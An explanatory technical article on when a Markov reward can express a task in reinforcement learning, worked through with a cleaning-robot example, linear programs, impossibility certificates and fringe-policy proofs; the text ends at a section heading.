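# The computational complexity of deciding whether a Markov reward can realise a task

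## What is being decided?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of computer science, agents learn by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. A reward is a number that the agent receives after each step. To get an agent to do a particular job, people have to express the job as a rule for assigning these numbers, and researchers have mostly assumed that a suitable rule exists. Richard Sutton, a founder of the field, stated this assumption in 2004 as the "reward hypothesis", the idea that whatever people mean by a goal or a purpose can be understood as maximising the expected sum of one numerical signal.

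In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) turned part of this hypothesis into a question with a definite answer: given a description of the world in which an agent acts and a description of a task, is there a reward of the standard kind under which earning the most reward amounts to doing the task? They proved that for some worlds and tasks no such reward exists, and that an algorithm can identify these cases in time that grows only polynomially with the length of the descriptions. Both results depend heavily on how worlds, tasks and descriptions are defined, so the definitions come first.

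### Environments, policies and rewards

An environment is a finite Markov decision process without a reward. It consists of a finite set of states S, a finite set of actions A, a discount factor γ (at least 0 and less than 1), a start state, and a table that gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

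Suppose a cleaning robot works in a flat with a kitchen and a hall. It starts in the kitchen. In either room it can sweep or mop, and both actions take it to the other room. This environment has two states, two actions and deterministic transitions.

A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. Policies here are deterministic unless stated otherwise, meaning they always pick the same action in a given state. The robot has four deterministic policies because it has two choices in each of two rooms.

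A Markov reward is a number that depends only on the current state, the action and possibly the next state. Suppose the robot gets 1 for sweeping, in either room, and 0 for mopping. Policies are compared by their start-state value, which is the expected sum of rewards from the start state, with a reward that arrives t steps from now multiplied by γ^t so that later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a robot that always sweeps has a value of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. A robot that sweeps only in the kitchen gets a reward at every second step, so its value is 1 + 0.81 + 0.6561 + …, or about 5.26. Sweeping only in the hall gives the same rewards one step later, so its value is 0.9 times as large.

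| In the kitchen | In the hall | Start-state value |
|---|---|---|
| sweep | sweep | 10 |
| sweep | mop | 5.26 |
| mop | sweep | 4.74 |
| mop | mop | 0 |

The values in the last column have meaning only as a ranking of the policies. Doubling every reward would double every value without changing the ranking. Abel and Ho (2026) make this point in *The syntax and semantics of goals* by comparing rewards to the syntax of a language, with preferences over ways of behaving as their meaning. In these terms, asking whether a reward exists for a task means asking whether the language of rewards can express that task.

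### Three ways to write down a task

Abel and colleagues think that identifying a task with its goal, or with the single best policy, leaves too much out. In a grid where the agent should reach a flag and avoid a fire, walking into the fire is surely worse than standing still, but naming the best policy does not distinguish between the two failures. They therefore consider three formats for describing tasks more flexibly.

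- An acceptable set is a non-empty set of deterministic policies that should beat all the others. They call it a SOAP, for "set of acceptable policies".
- A policy ordering is a list of comparisons between policies: this one is better than that one, these two are equally good. The ordering may be partial, so the designer can leave some pairs uncompared.
- A trajectory ordering is a list of comparisons between particular sequences of states and actions, all of the same length N and all beginning at the start state. The designer might prefer, for example, that the robot's first two jobs be a sweep and then a mop, and not the reverse.

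A reward realises a task in an environment when the values it induces satisfy every comparison in the task. For a policy ordering, these are start-state values. For a trajectory ordering, they are the discounted sums of reward along each trajectory, which involve no expectation because the trajectory is already fixed.

A reward can realise an acceptable set in two senses, so the decision problem must specify which one is meant. Under equal realisation, all acceptable policies tie for the highest start-state value and every other policy scores lower. Under range realisation, the acceptable policies may differ in value, but each must beat every unacceptable one. Equal realisation is stricter, as the robot example shows. Let the task be "do not mop both rooms", which makes three of the four policies acceptable. The reward in the table realises this task in the range sense, because the acceptable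 policies score 10, 5.26 and 4.74 and the fourth scores 0. No reward realises it in the equal sense. If sweeping everywhere ties with mopping only the hall, then mopping and sweeping are worth the same in the hall, and the same argument applies to the kitchen. Mopping both rooms then ties with the other three policies. Abel and colleagues treat the equal sense as standard, partly because an acceptable set in that sense is a policy ordering with two ranks.

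How much of an ordering over policies a task should contain is debatable. Skalse and Abate (2024) argue in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that it should rank all of them. They reason that in a complicated environment the learner will probably never find the best policy, so the reward should also rank the mediocre ones correctly. Ranking every policy makes the task description much longer, which greatly affects the complexity results.

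### The problem and its assumptions

With these definitions the question splits into two computational problems.

Decision problem: given an environment and a task, does any Markov reward realise the task in that environment?

Construction problem: given the same input, output a reward that realises the task, or report that none exists.

Abel and colleagues solve both problems with a linear program whose unknowns are the rewards. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, restates the decision problem for acceptable sets in a slightly more general form, in which the designer supplies a list of good policies and a list of bad ones. The reward must make every good policy optimal and no bad policy optimal, while a policy on neither list may be optimal or not. In the original form, every deterministic policy not listed as good counts as bad.

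The result assumes that the environment is finite and that the designer knows its transition probabilities exactly, since they are part of the input. The discount factor is also part of the input, so the designer can't adjust it to make the task easier to express. Rewards are deterministic and Markov and can be any real numbers, and the task compares only deterministic policies. Start-state value is the only criterion, so a reward that realises the task may still be a very poor one to learn from.

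The start-state assumption is fairly mild, because if the agent might begin in any of several states, one can add an artificial start state from which every action leads to those states with the right probabilities. A different criterion would require the good policies to be better from every state, not just from the start. Abel and colleagues set that criterion aside for simplicity, noting that many tasks that fail under their own criterion also fail under the every-state one.

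A more basic objection is that the set-up requires too much in advance. A designer who can write down the acceptable policies could presumably give one to the agent without using rewards at all. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) press a version of this objection in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*. They argue that if a goal is defined by the behaviour that achieves it, there is little need for intelligence except to carry out the behaviour or re-express it. They prefer to start from preferences over histories of experience, which one can state without knowing the environment. Abel and colleagues instead picture a designer, Alice, who may understand the situation far better than the learner, Bob, and who uses reward to convey the task to him. The objection seems right about engineering practice, where nobody has a list of good policies to hand, but it is weaker against the theoretical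 question of whether rewards can express a given preference. The answer to that question is worth knowing even if one would seldom write the preference out in full.

### Why the answer can be no

Abel and colleagues give two examples of tasks that no Markov reward can realise, each for a quite different reason. Both examples also apply to the robot.

In the first case, the kitchen door is locked, so the robot stays in the kitchen whatever it does. The only acceptable policy is "mop the kitchen, sweep the hall". This differs from "mop both rooms" only in its instruction for the hall, which the robot never reaches. The robot therefore behaves the same way and collects the same rewards under both policies, so their values are equal whatever the rewards are. The task requires the acceptable policy to have a strictly higher value, so no reward realises it.

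This is hard to blame on rewards. Bowling and colleagues observe that the task demands a preference between two identical streams of experience, which their framework rules out by assumption. Miura likewise calls a task inconsistent if some good policy and some bad policy visit each state and action equally often, after discounting, and sets such tasks aside as degenerate. Under the original definitions, however, these tasks are valid inputs, and the correct answer for them is no.

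When only one policy is acceptable, unreached states are the only obstacle. Suppose the reward is 0 when the agent does what the policy prescribes and −1 when it does anything else. The prescribed policy then has value 0, and any policy that departs from it in a state the agent reaches has a negative value. Departures in unreached states don't lower the value. Skalse and Abate similarly remark that expressing a task becomes "rather trivial" if the task is only to make one given deterministic policy optimal. The problem becomes difficult when several policies are acceptable.

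The second example is of that kind. The door is unlocked again, and the task is to use each cleaning method in exactly one of the two rooms. Two policies are acceptable, mopping only the kitchen or mopping only the hall, so the task is an exclusive-or. A household could sensibly want this so that it always has one dry floor to walk on.

The robot moves on whatever it does, so each choice in the hall adds the same amount to the total reward regardless of the choice in the kitchen. Sweeping the kitchen and mopping the hall must earn more than sweeping both rooms, so mopping the hall must be worth more than sweeping it. But mopping the kitchen and sweeping the hall must also earn more than mopping both rooms, so sweeping the hall must be worth more than mopping it. No rewards can satisfy both requirements. This is true whether or not the two acceptable policies tie, so neither equal realisation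 nor range realisation is possible.

Abel and colleagues prove that, with two states and two actions, no Markov reward can express the exclusive-or task, even if the designer also chooses the transition probabilities or the discount factor. In their more familiar example, the state is the agent's position in a grid, and no Markov reward expresses "always move in the same direction". The four policies that always go left, right, up or down cannot all beat the policies that mix directions, because whether moving left is correct in one cell depends on what the agent does in the others.

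That dependence is the main problem, and it can be read as a fault in the reward or in the preference. Bowling and colleagues more or less take the second view. They show that the exclusive-or task violates an axiom they call temporal γ-indifference. Roughly, the axiom requires that placing the same step before two possible futures either shrinks the difference between them by a fixed factor or leaves it unchanged, so the step can never reverse which future is better. In the exclusive-or task, a step can reverse it, because the household wants the hall swept if the kitchen was mopped, and mopped if the kitchen was swept.

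The household can still get what it wants if something else in the problem changes. If the state recorded the robot's last job as well as its location, a Markov reward could favour switching methods. Bowling and colleagues report that Abel and others later resolved the example by enlarging the state in a similar way. Miura keeps the states as they are and instead accepts a policy if it meets a minimum on each of several rewards. For the robot, this amounts to accepting any policy whose value in the table lies between 2 and 8, which selects only the two policies wanted. With the original states and a single number to maximise, there is still no reward that realises the task.

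### What "polynomial time" measures

In complexity theory, a problem is an infinite family of questions, each called an instance. "Is there a reward for this robot and this task?" is an instance, and a person can answer it by hand. The theory is about how the work grows as instances get longer. As in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory*, the length of an instance is the number of symbols needed to write it down, and an algorithm's running time at a given length is the most steps it takes on any input of that length.

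The class P contains the decision problems that some algorithm solves in a number of steps that is at most a fixed power of the input length, such as n² or n³ for an input of n symbols. Cook (2022) notes in *The P versus NP Problem* that researchers routinely equate polynomial time with feasibility, although this is not literally true. For example, an algorithm that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps is polynomial but could not finish in practice on an input of ten symbols.

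NP contains the decision problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs, called certificates, that a computer can check in polynomial time. The standard example is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula's variables can be set to true or false so that the formula is true. Such a setting is easy to check, though finding one may take a long search. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time, so a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for all of them. Problems in coNP have short certificates for "no" answers. One example is deciding whether a formula is true under every setting, since one setting that makes it false proves the answer is "no". Deciding whether a given reward makes every unlisted policy worse than the listed ones is also in coNP, because one unlisted policy that isn't worse proves the answer is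 "no". Being in coNP does not make a problem hard, since coNP also contains everything in P. A problem is coNP-hard if every problem in coNP can be translated into it in polynomial time.

PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes all of NP and coNP, because a machine can try every possible certificate in turn and reuse the same memory each time. Nobody has proved that any of these classes is bigger than P, but most specialists believe that they are. A hardness result is therefore strong evidence against a fast algorithm, but not a proof that none exists.

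Constructing a solution may be harder than deciding whether one exists. Cook gives the example of composite numbers, which are whole numbers with a divisor other than 1 and themselves. A polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether a number is composite, but nobody has published a polynomial-time method for finding such a divisor on ordinary computers, which is the factoring problem. It is therefore a substantive part of Abel and colleagues' result that their procedure also constructs the reward when the answer is "yes".

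We still need to specify which input the time is polynomial in. A deterministic policy chooses one of |A| actions in each of |S| states, so an environment has |A|^|S| deterministic policies. For the robot this is 2² = 4. The grid with the flag and the fire has nine cells in which the agent must choose among four directions, so it has 4⁹ = 262,144 policies. An environment with 100 states and two actions has 2¹⁰⁰ policies, or roughly 10³⁰, although its transition table has only 20,000 entries.

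A designer who ranks every policy in that last environment has to write a list with 2¹⁰⁰ items. An algorithm polynomial in the length of that list would meet the definition but be useless in practice. Abel and colleagues measure the size of a policy ordering by the number of comparisons it contains, which they note can reach |A|^|S| in the worst case. The guarantee is useful when the list is short. For example, twenty comparisons between policies on 100 states make a small input, and the time to process them is polynomial in its length.

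Acceptable sets are harder to handle because the designer lists only the good policies, and every policy left out counts as bad. Listing two good policies on 100 states takes a few hundred symbols, yet it implies about 10³⁰ strict comparisons with bad policies. A procedure that wrote out each comparison would take time exponential in the length of its input. The problem for acceptable sets is in P only because Abel and colleagues found that a small part of these comparisons guarantees the rest, namely those with bad policies that differ from a good one in a single state.

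## How does a linear program decide whether a ranking can be realised?

The method is simplest for a policy ordering, because the designer has already written out every comparison that the reward must satisfy. (Acceptable sets need an extra step, since most of their comparisons are implicit.) Abel and colleagues turn each comparison into a linear constraint on the rewards, then use a standard solver to check whether any rewards satisfy all the constraints. This is a linear program, which maximises a linear function subject to linear equalities and inequalities, and algorithms can solve it in polynomial time. The constraints are linear because a policy's value is a linear function of the rewards, even though it depends on the policy in a more complicated way.

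### From a policy to its occupancy vector

The occupancy vector ρ of a policy has one entry for each state-action pair. The entry is the expected number of times the agent takes that action in that state, with an occurrence after t steps weighted by γ^t.

Nobody has to add up this infinite series term by term. Let d(s) be the expected discounted number of visits to state s. The agent is in s either because it started there or because it arrived from some state one step earlier, so

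d(s) = (1 if s is the start state, otherwise 0) + γ × Σ d(s′) × P(s | s′),

where the sum runs over all states s′, and P(s | s′) is the probability that the policy's action in s′ leads to s. This gives |S| linear equations in |S| unknowns, and they have exactly one solution whenever γ is less than 1. The entry ρ(s, a) is then d(s) for the action that the policy picks in s, and 0 for every other action.

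The cleaning robot again starts in the kitchen and changes rooms after every job, but γ is now 1/2 to keep the fractions short. The equations are d(kitchen) = 1 + ½ d(hall) and d(hall) = ½ d(kitchen), so the kitchen gets 4/3 discounted visits and the hall gets 2/3. These figures are the same for all four policies because the robot changes rooms whichever job it does. In the table, SM means "sweep the kitchen, mop the hall", and the other labels work the same way.

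| Policy | Kitchen, sweep | Kitchen, mop | Hall, sweep | Hall, mop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SS | 4/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 0 |
| SM | 4/3 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |
| MS | 0 | 4/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| MM | 0 | 4/3 | 0 | 2/3 |

A policy's start-state value is the dot product R·ρ, which multiplies each reward in the vector R by the matching entry of ρ and adds up the results. If sweeping earns 1 and mopping earns 0, the values are 2 for SS, 4/3 for SM, 2/3 for MS and 0 for MM.

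*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes this calculation as two steps. The first maps policies to occupancy vectors and does not involve the reward. The second maps those vectors linearly to values. This separation makes the search for a reward easy. The designer's list contains particular policies, so a computer can calculate their occupancy vectors once, before the search begins, leaving only the linear step.

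The same method works for rewards that also depend on the next state. Replacing R(s, a, s′) with its average over the possible next states leaves every policy's value unchanged, so allowing these rewards makes no additional policy orderings realisable. Requiring rewards to depend on the state alone, however, can make some orderings unrealisable, because it adds equations that give all actions in a state the same reward. For the robot, every policy would then have the same value, and no strict comparison would be possible.

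### From comparisons to a program

If policy A should beat policy B, the reward must satisfy R·(ρ_A − ρ_B) > 0. If they should tie, the same expression must equal 0. Both conditions are linear in R, but linear programs don't accept strict inequalities. Simply replacing ">" with "≥" would be useless, because a reward of 0 everywhere would satisfy every constraint. Abel and colleagues therefore introduce a margin ε, the smallest gap across all the strict comparisons, and make it as large as possible. With one addition, explained below, the program is to maximise ε subject to:

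- R·(ρ_A − ρ_B) ≥ ε for every comparison "A is better than B";
- R·(ρ_A − ρ_B) = 0 for every comparison "A and B are equally good";
- −1 ≤ R(s, a) ≤ 1 for every state and action.

The task is realisable exactly when the largest ε is positive, and the solver then returns a reward that realises it. Setting R and ε to 0 always satisfies the constraints, so the maximum is exactly 0 when the task is not realisable. The only exception is a task made up entirely of ties, where ε appears in no constraint. The zero reward realises any such task, so the program is unnecessary.

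The bound on R is an addition to Algorithm 1, the pseudocode that Abel and colleagues print for acceptable sets. Without it, the program has no maximum in exactly the cases where the answer is "yes". If some reward achieves a margin of 0.1, multiplying every reward by a million raises the margin to 100,000. A typical solver would report that the problem is unbounded and might not return a usable reward. Adding the bound fixes this and excludes no realisable task, because dividing a successful reward by its largest absolute entry brings it within the limits without changing any comparison.

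Another repair is to fix ε at 1 and ask only whether the constraints have a solution. Ball (2023), in *A Unified Theorem of the Alternative for Linear Inequalities*, uses this method in a proof, noting that one can always scale up strict inequalities until the gaps are at least 1. Both repairs give the same yes-or-no answer. The bounded version also finds a reward with the widest margin, though that margin scales with the bound. If rewards could range from −10 to 10, every margin would be ten times as large.

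### Three tasks for the robot

Suppose SS should beat the other three policies. Let x be the reward for sweeping minus the reward for mopping in the kitchen, and let y be the same difference in the hall. SS then beats SM by (2/3)y, MS by (4/3)x, and MM by the sum of the two. Since each reward lies between −1 and 1, neither x nor y can exceed 2, so SS can beat SM by at most 4/3. A reward of 1 for sweeping and −1 for mopping in both rooms achieves a margin of 4/3, so the task is realisable. The solver may return a different reward, because any x between 1 and 2 gives the same margin when y is 2.

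In the exclusive-or task, the acceptable policies, SM and MS, must each earn more than the unacceptable ones, SS and MM. The occupancy vectors of SM and MS sum to (4/3, 4/3, 2/3, 2/3), and so do those of SS and MM. The two pairs therefore earn the same total whatever the rewards are. No reward can make each acceptable policy earn more than each unacceptable one, because the acceptable pair would then have a higher total, so the largest possible margin is 0.

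The same argument doesn't rule out rewards that depend on earlier history. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways to specify objectives, including reward machines, which are rewards with a small finite memory. A reward machine could reward the robot for switching methods between jobs. The addition above counts only rooms and jobs, whereas the machine's rewards also depend on its memory.

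The third task is "do not mop both rooms", which makes SS, SM and MS acceptable. As before, a reward of 1 for sweeping and 0 for mopping realises it in the range sense, but no reward realises it in the equal sense. The occupancy vectors give a shorter proof that no such reward exists. The table shows that ρ_MM = ρ_SM + ρ_MS − ρ_SS, so if SS, SM and MS all had the same value v, MM would also have value v + v − v = v.

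This argument requires all three acceptable policies to tie. In their written proof, Abel and colleagues mention only the tie between SM and MS, which is not enough in this environment. For example, if sweeping earns 1 in the kitchen and 2 in the hall, and mopping earns 0, then SM and MS both earn 4/3 while MM earns 0. The proof's conclusion still holds, because SS earns 8/3 under that reward, which breaks the required three-way tie.

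### Ranking trajectories instead

A trajectory has a count vector with one entry for each state-action pair. A pair that occurs at step i adds γ^i to its entry, counting steps from 0. If γ = 1/2 and the robot sweeps the kitchen, mops the hall and sweeps the kitchen again, the entry for sweeping the kitchen is 1 + 1/4 = 5/4 and the entry for mopping the hall is 1/2. The discounted return is the dot product of R with this vector. The linear program is the same as before, with count vectors in place of occupancy vectors. It does not use transition probabilities.

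Abel and colleagues' proof for trajectory orderings appears to contain a sign error. For two trajectories τ_i and τ_j, they print the constraint τ_i·R − τ_j·R ≤ ε, where ε is a non-negative number to be maximised. A reward of 0 everywhere satisfies this constraint however large ε is, so the program would accept every list of strict comparisons, including impossible ones. If τ_i is the worse trajectory, the constraint should be τ_i·R + ε ≤ τ_j·R. Algorithm 1 has this form for policies, so the theorem is not in doubt.

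The proof also describes R as a vector of length N, the number of steps, but R should have one entry for each state-action pair. With one entry per step, the same action in the same state could earn different rewards at different times, so the reward would no longer be Markov.

An ordering of trajectories can include preferences that no comparison of deterministic policies could, because a trajectory may contain different actions on different visits to the same state. Suppose the robot cleans the kitchen, mops the hall, then cleans the kitchen again. The household prefers sweeping the kitchen on the first visit and mopping it on the second to sweeping it twice or mopping it twice. To rank above sweeping twice, this plan needs mopping the kitchen to earn more than sweeping it, and to rank above mopping twice, it needs the reverse. A Markov reward can satisfy either comparison alone, but not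 both.

### Why every "no" has a short proof

In each of these impossible tasks, some of the comparisons cancel out when added together. This is the only way an ordering can fail. Each strict comparison gives a difference vector, which is the occupancy vector of the better policy minus that of the worse one. Each tie also gives a difference vector, with the subtraction done in either order. The task is unrealisable exactly when some weighted sum of these vectors is zero, where the weights on strict comparisons are non-negative, at least one of those weights is positive, and the weights on ties can have either sign.

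Such weights rule out any reward that realises the task. A reward that realised it would have a positive dot product with each strict difference and a dot product of zero with each tie. The weighted sum would then have a positive dot product with the reward, which is impossible because the sum is the zero vector.

It is harder to show that suitable weights exist whenever the task is unrealisable. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Motzkin transposition theorem* gives the general result for systems that mix strict inequalities, weak inequalities and equations. When a task contains only strict comparisons, Gordan's older theorem is enough. Farkas' lemma covers systems without strict inequalities, so it applies once the gaps are required to be at least 1. Ball proves a version that covers all these cases. The proof eliminates the unknowns one at a time, much as in solving simultaneous equations.

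The weights are therefore a certificate of impossibility. For the exclusive-or task, a weight of 1 on each of "SM beats SS" and "MS beats MM" is enough. The kitchen request needs unequal weights. If we count only kitchen sweeps and kitchen mops, the preferred trajectory minus sweeping twice is (−1/4, 1/4), and the preferred trajectory minus mopping twice is (1, −1). Four times the first vector plus the second is zero, so the weights are 4 and 1.

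Other failures have the same kind of certificate. When the kitchen door is locked, "mop the kitchen, sweep the hall" and "mop both rooms" have identical occupancy vectors, so their difference is zero and that single comparison, with weight 1, is a certificate. If a designer ranks A above B, B above C and C above A, the three differences sum to zero in every environment.

A certificate can be short even when the list of comparisons is long. The differences between occupancy vectors all satisfy |S| balance equations, one for each state, so they have only |S|(|A| − 1) independent directions. A standard result in linear programming then implies that at most |S|(|A| − 1) + 1 comparisons need non-zero weights. With 100 states and two actions, this is at most 101, even if the designer supplied a million.

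If the discount factor and transition probabilities are fractions, the occupancy vectors are too, and the weights can also be exact fractions. This follows from Ball's observation that the theorem holds in any ordered field, including the rational numbers. The weights solve a system of linear equations, so their numerators and denominators have only polynomially many digits. Someone who doubts a solver's "no" can check it by recomputing the relevant vectors and their weighted sum. A designer can also use the certificate to see which comparisons conflict, since the task would remain unrealisable even if all the others were dropped.

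### The same condition in geometric terms

A task that consists of a list of good policies and a list of bad ones is realised in the range sense when a single reward and a threshold put every good policy at or above the threshold and every bad policy below it. Miura gives a geometric condition for when this is possible, treating each policy's occupancy vector as a point. The convex hull of a set of points is the set of all their weighted averages, with non-negative weights that sum to 1. Miura shows that a suitable reward and threshold exist exactly when the convex hull of the good points does not meet the convex hull of the bad points.

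Miura's condition agrees with the certificates. A point in both hulls is a weighted average of good occupancy vectors and also of bad ones. Multiplying each good policy's weight by each bad policy's weight gives a weight for every good-bad comparison, and the differences, weighted this way, add up to zero. Conversely, if such a sum is zero, scaling its weights to add up to 1 and collecting the good and bad vectors on opposite sides gives a point in both hulls.

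For the robot, the hulls meet at (2/3, 2/3, 1/3, 1/3). Tossing a fair coin at the start to choose between SM and MS produces this point, and so does tossing it to choose between SS and MM. Both tosses lead to the same expected number of each job in each room, so every reward gives them the same expected value. Miura suggests reading such tasks as violations of the independence axiom of expected utility theory, which says that mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, should not change which is preferred.

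*The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the occupancy vectors of all policies, including those that choose actions at random, as a convex polytope, a flat-sided shape defined by linear constraints. For the robot, this shape is a rectangle with the four deterministic policies at its corners. Moving along one pair of sides changes what the robot does in the kitchen, and moving along the other pair changes what it does in the hall. SM and MS differ in both rooms, so they are at opposite corners. A reward with a threshold corresponds to a straight line across the rectangle, and no straight line can separate SM and MS from the other two corners.

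The robot has four policies, so there are 15 possible non-empty acceptable sets. A line can separate any one corner of the rectangle, any two neighbouring corners or any three corners from the rest, and all four corners pass a low enough threshold. Rewards can therefore realise 13 of the 15 sets in the range sense, all except the two pairs of opposite corners.

Fewer sets are realisable in the equal sense. A linear function on a rectangle is largest at a corner, along a side or on the whole rectangle, so only nine sets are realisable. The four sets with three policies are realisable in the other sense but not in this one. The same reasoning applies to larger environments, where a set is realisable in the equal sense exactly when it consists of all the deterministic policies on some face of the polytope.

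Abel and colleagues also claim that changing the transition probabilities can't make the exclusive-or task realisable. Their proof asserts this without working through the possible transitions, but a short geometric argument proves it. With two states and two actions, differences between occupancy vectors have at most two independent directions. So if the robot visits both rooms under every policy, the four deterministic policies are the corners of a flat, four-sided convex shape. Two policies that share an action in one room are joined by an edge, because both have a zero entry for the other action in that room and no policy has a negative one. SM and MS share no action, so they are at opposite corners. The diagonals of such a shape always cross, so the task fails. If some policy never reaches the hall, changing its action there gives an identical occupancy vector. One of these two policies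 is acceptable and the other is not, so the task fails in this case too.

If rewards lie between −1 and 1, linear programming duality implies that the largest margin in the range sense equals the distance between the two hulls, measured as the sum of the absolute differences in each coordinate. For "do not mop both rooms", the point in the good hull closest to MM is MS. They differ by 2/3 in each of two coordinates, so the largest margin is 4/3. For the exclusive-or task, the distance is zero.

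Miura leaves an algorithm for future work, but a small change to Abel and colleagues' linear program checks the single-reward condition when the good and bad policies are listed explicitly. The modified program adds the threshold c as an unknown and requires R·ρ ≥ c + ε for every good policy and R·ρ ≤ c for every bad one. With a hundred good policies and a hundred bad ones, this takes 200 constraints, whereas comparing each good policy with each bad one would take 10,000.

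When a task uses several rewards and good policies must reach a minimum on each, Miura's only condition is that no bad point lies inside the convex hull of the good points. Deterministic policies meet this condition unless a good and a bad policy have the same occupancy vector, because each deterministic policy's vector is a corner of the polytope and a corner is never an average of other points. Several rewards can therefore express the exclusive-or task, although a single reward cannot.

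### An earlier program for inferring rewards

Finding rewards by linear programming is a much older idea than the question of which tasks rewards can express. Ng and Russell proposed it in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of finding a reward that an expert's behaviour would maximise. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) calls their method "early and foundational".

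Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, restate the program in full for an expert whose policy is known. Its constraints require that, in every state, the expert's action leads on average to next states at least as valuable as those any other action leads to. Every reward must also lie between −r_max and r_max. Zhu and colleagues explain that r_max can be any positive number, because it serves only to keep the program bounded. The earlier program therefore already had the bound that Algorithm 1 lacks.

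The constraints in Ng and Russell's program are weak inequalities, so a reward of 0 everywhere satisfies them. Ng and Russell call the existence of many rewards that satisfy the constraints "degeneracy". They address it by maximising the sum, over all states, of the gap between the value of the expert's action and that of the next-best action, minus a penalty for large rewards. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023) attributes the program's linearity to the fact, also used by Abel and colleagues, that values are linear in occupancy vectors once the rewards are fixed.

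Maximising a sum of gaps is reasonable for guessing what an expert wants, but it can't replace the margin ε in a decision procedure. The sum can be positive while some gaps are zero, so a positive result doesn't guarantee that every comparison is strict. The penalty can also cause the program to miss a solution. Zhu and colleagues prove that a reward of 0 everywhere is optimal above a certain penalty weight.

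In an experiment on a 16-by-16 grid, they recovered a reward from an optimal policy and then computed an optimal policy for that reward. The two policies chose the same action in 94% of the states. Since the program's constraints make the original policy optimal under the recovered reward, the remaining 6% are probably states where several actions tie or nearly tie.

Ng and Russell's program also needs few constraints to establish that a policy is optimal, because a policy is optimal in every state if no change of action in a single state would improve it. The program has one constraint for each state and each alternative action, which makes |S|(|A| − 1) in total. The 16-by-16 grid has 256 states and five actions, so 1,024 constraints are enough to establish that the expert's policy is at least as good as the other 5²⁵⁶ − 1 deterministic policies.

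## How is a set of acceptable policies tested without comparing every policy?

An acceptable set usually requires far too many comparisons to write out, so Abel and colleagues compare the acceptable policies only with the fringe, the unacceptable policies that differ from some acceptable policy in exactly one state. They prove that if a reward makes every acceptable policy beat the whole fringe, every acceptable policy also beats all the other unacceptable policies. With two acceptable policies, 100 states and two actions, the fringe has at most 200 members.

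### Improving a policy one state at a time

The proof relies on the policy improvement theorem, a classical result. Suppose that, under a fixed reward, an agent in some state s would earn more by taking action a once and then returning to its policy. The theorem implies that always taking a in s raises the value of s and lowers the value of no state. Mansour and Singh (2013), in *On the Complexity of Policy Iteration*, pair this with another standard result, that every suboptimal policy has at least one such improvement. They also show that if two policies differ in only one state, one of them is at least as good as the other from every state.

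We can therefore start from any policy and keep making single-state improvements. Each change raises the value of at least one state and lowers none, so no policy recurs. There are finitely many policies, so the sequence must end, and it can end only at a policy that is optimal from every state. We call such a sequence an improving path.

Improving paths can be very long. In *Lower Bounds for Policy Iteration on Multi-action MDPs* (2020), Ashutosh, Consul and colleagues construct environments with n states (not counting the terminal one) in which a path can pass through at least |A|^(n/2) policies. With 100 states and two actions, that is 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵. This doesn't slow the test down, because the proof only needs a path to exist and the test doesn't have to follow it.

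A short path also always exists. Suppose we pick an optimal policy and, in each state, keep only its action and the current policy's. If the current policy is suboptimal, it can still be improved in this smaller environment, and the only possible improvement is a switch to the optimal policy's action in some state. Repeating this reaches an optimum after at most |S| switches.

### Why beating the fringe is enough

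Suppose a reward gives every acceptable policy a higher value at the start state than every fringe policy. An improving path leads from any acceptable policy to an optimal one, changing the policy in one state at a time and never making it worse. If the path left the acceptable set, the first policy outside would be in the fringe, yet at least as good as the acceptable policy before it. That contradicts the assumption, so the path stays inside the set and the optimal policy it reaches is acceptable.

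An improving path leads from any unacceptable policy B to an optimum. If this is not the acceptable optimum just found, the path can be extended by switching to the acceptable optimum's actions, one state at a time, in the states where the two policies differ. Any mixture of two optimal policies is optimal, so these switches leave every value unchanged. The full path starts outside the acceptable set and ends inside it, so the last unacceptable policy on it is in the fringe. That fringe policy is at least as good as B, and every acceptable policy beats it, so every acceptable policy also beats B.

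Abel and colleagues' proof omits the extra switches. It refers to "the" optimal policy, although several policies may tie for best. Adding the switches accounts for ties without changing the result.

The proof also shows that if every acceptable policy beats the fringe by a margin of at least ε, it beats every other unacceptable policy by at least ε. Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020) prove the case with a single acceptable policy in *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks*. They studied how an attacker could tamper with a learner's rewards and transitions to make it adopt a chosen policy. They show that the chosen policy beats all |A|^|S| − 1 rivals by at least ε if and only if it beats its |S||A| − |S| one-state neighbours by at least ε. Their result assumes that every policy visits every state.

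Without that assumption, an improvement may not change the start-state value. For example, a robot that never enters the hall gains nothing from a policy that cleans the hall better. The proof still holds, because it only requires that the start-state value never falls along the path, but the comparisons with the fringe must be strict.

To see why, suppose that sweeping the kitchen gives a reward of 1 and keeps the robot there, while mopping it gives 0 and sends the robot to the hall for good. In the hall, sweeping gives 0 and mopping gives 10. With γ = 1/2, always sweeping has a start-state value of 2. Changing only the hall's action leaves this at 2, and changing only the kitchen's action reduces it to 0, but changing both raises it to 10. A test that let an acceptable policy tie with its neighbours would wrongly accept "always sweep" as optimal, whereas the strict test rejects it because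 it ties with the policy that changes only the hall's action.

Any reward that realises the task also satisfies the smaller program, because every fringe policy is unacceptable and so every comparison in the smaller program is also part of the original task. If no reward satisfies the smaller program, the task is therefore unrealisable.

All of this assumes that the agent can choose its action separately in each state, which it can't do when some states look the same to it.

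### A quick way to rule out some tasks

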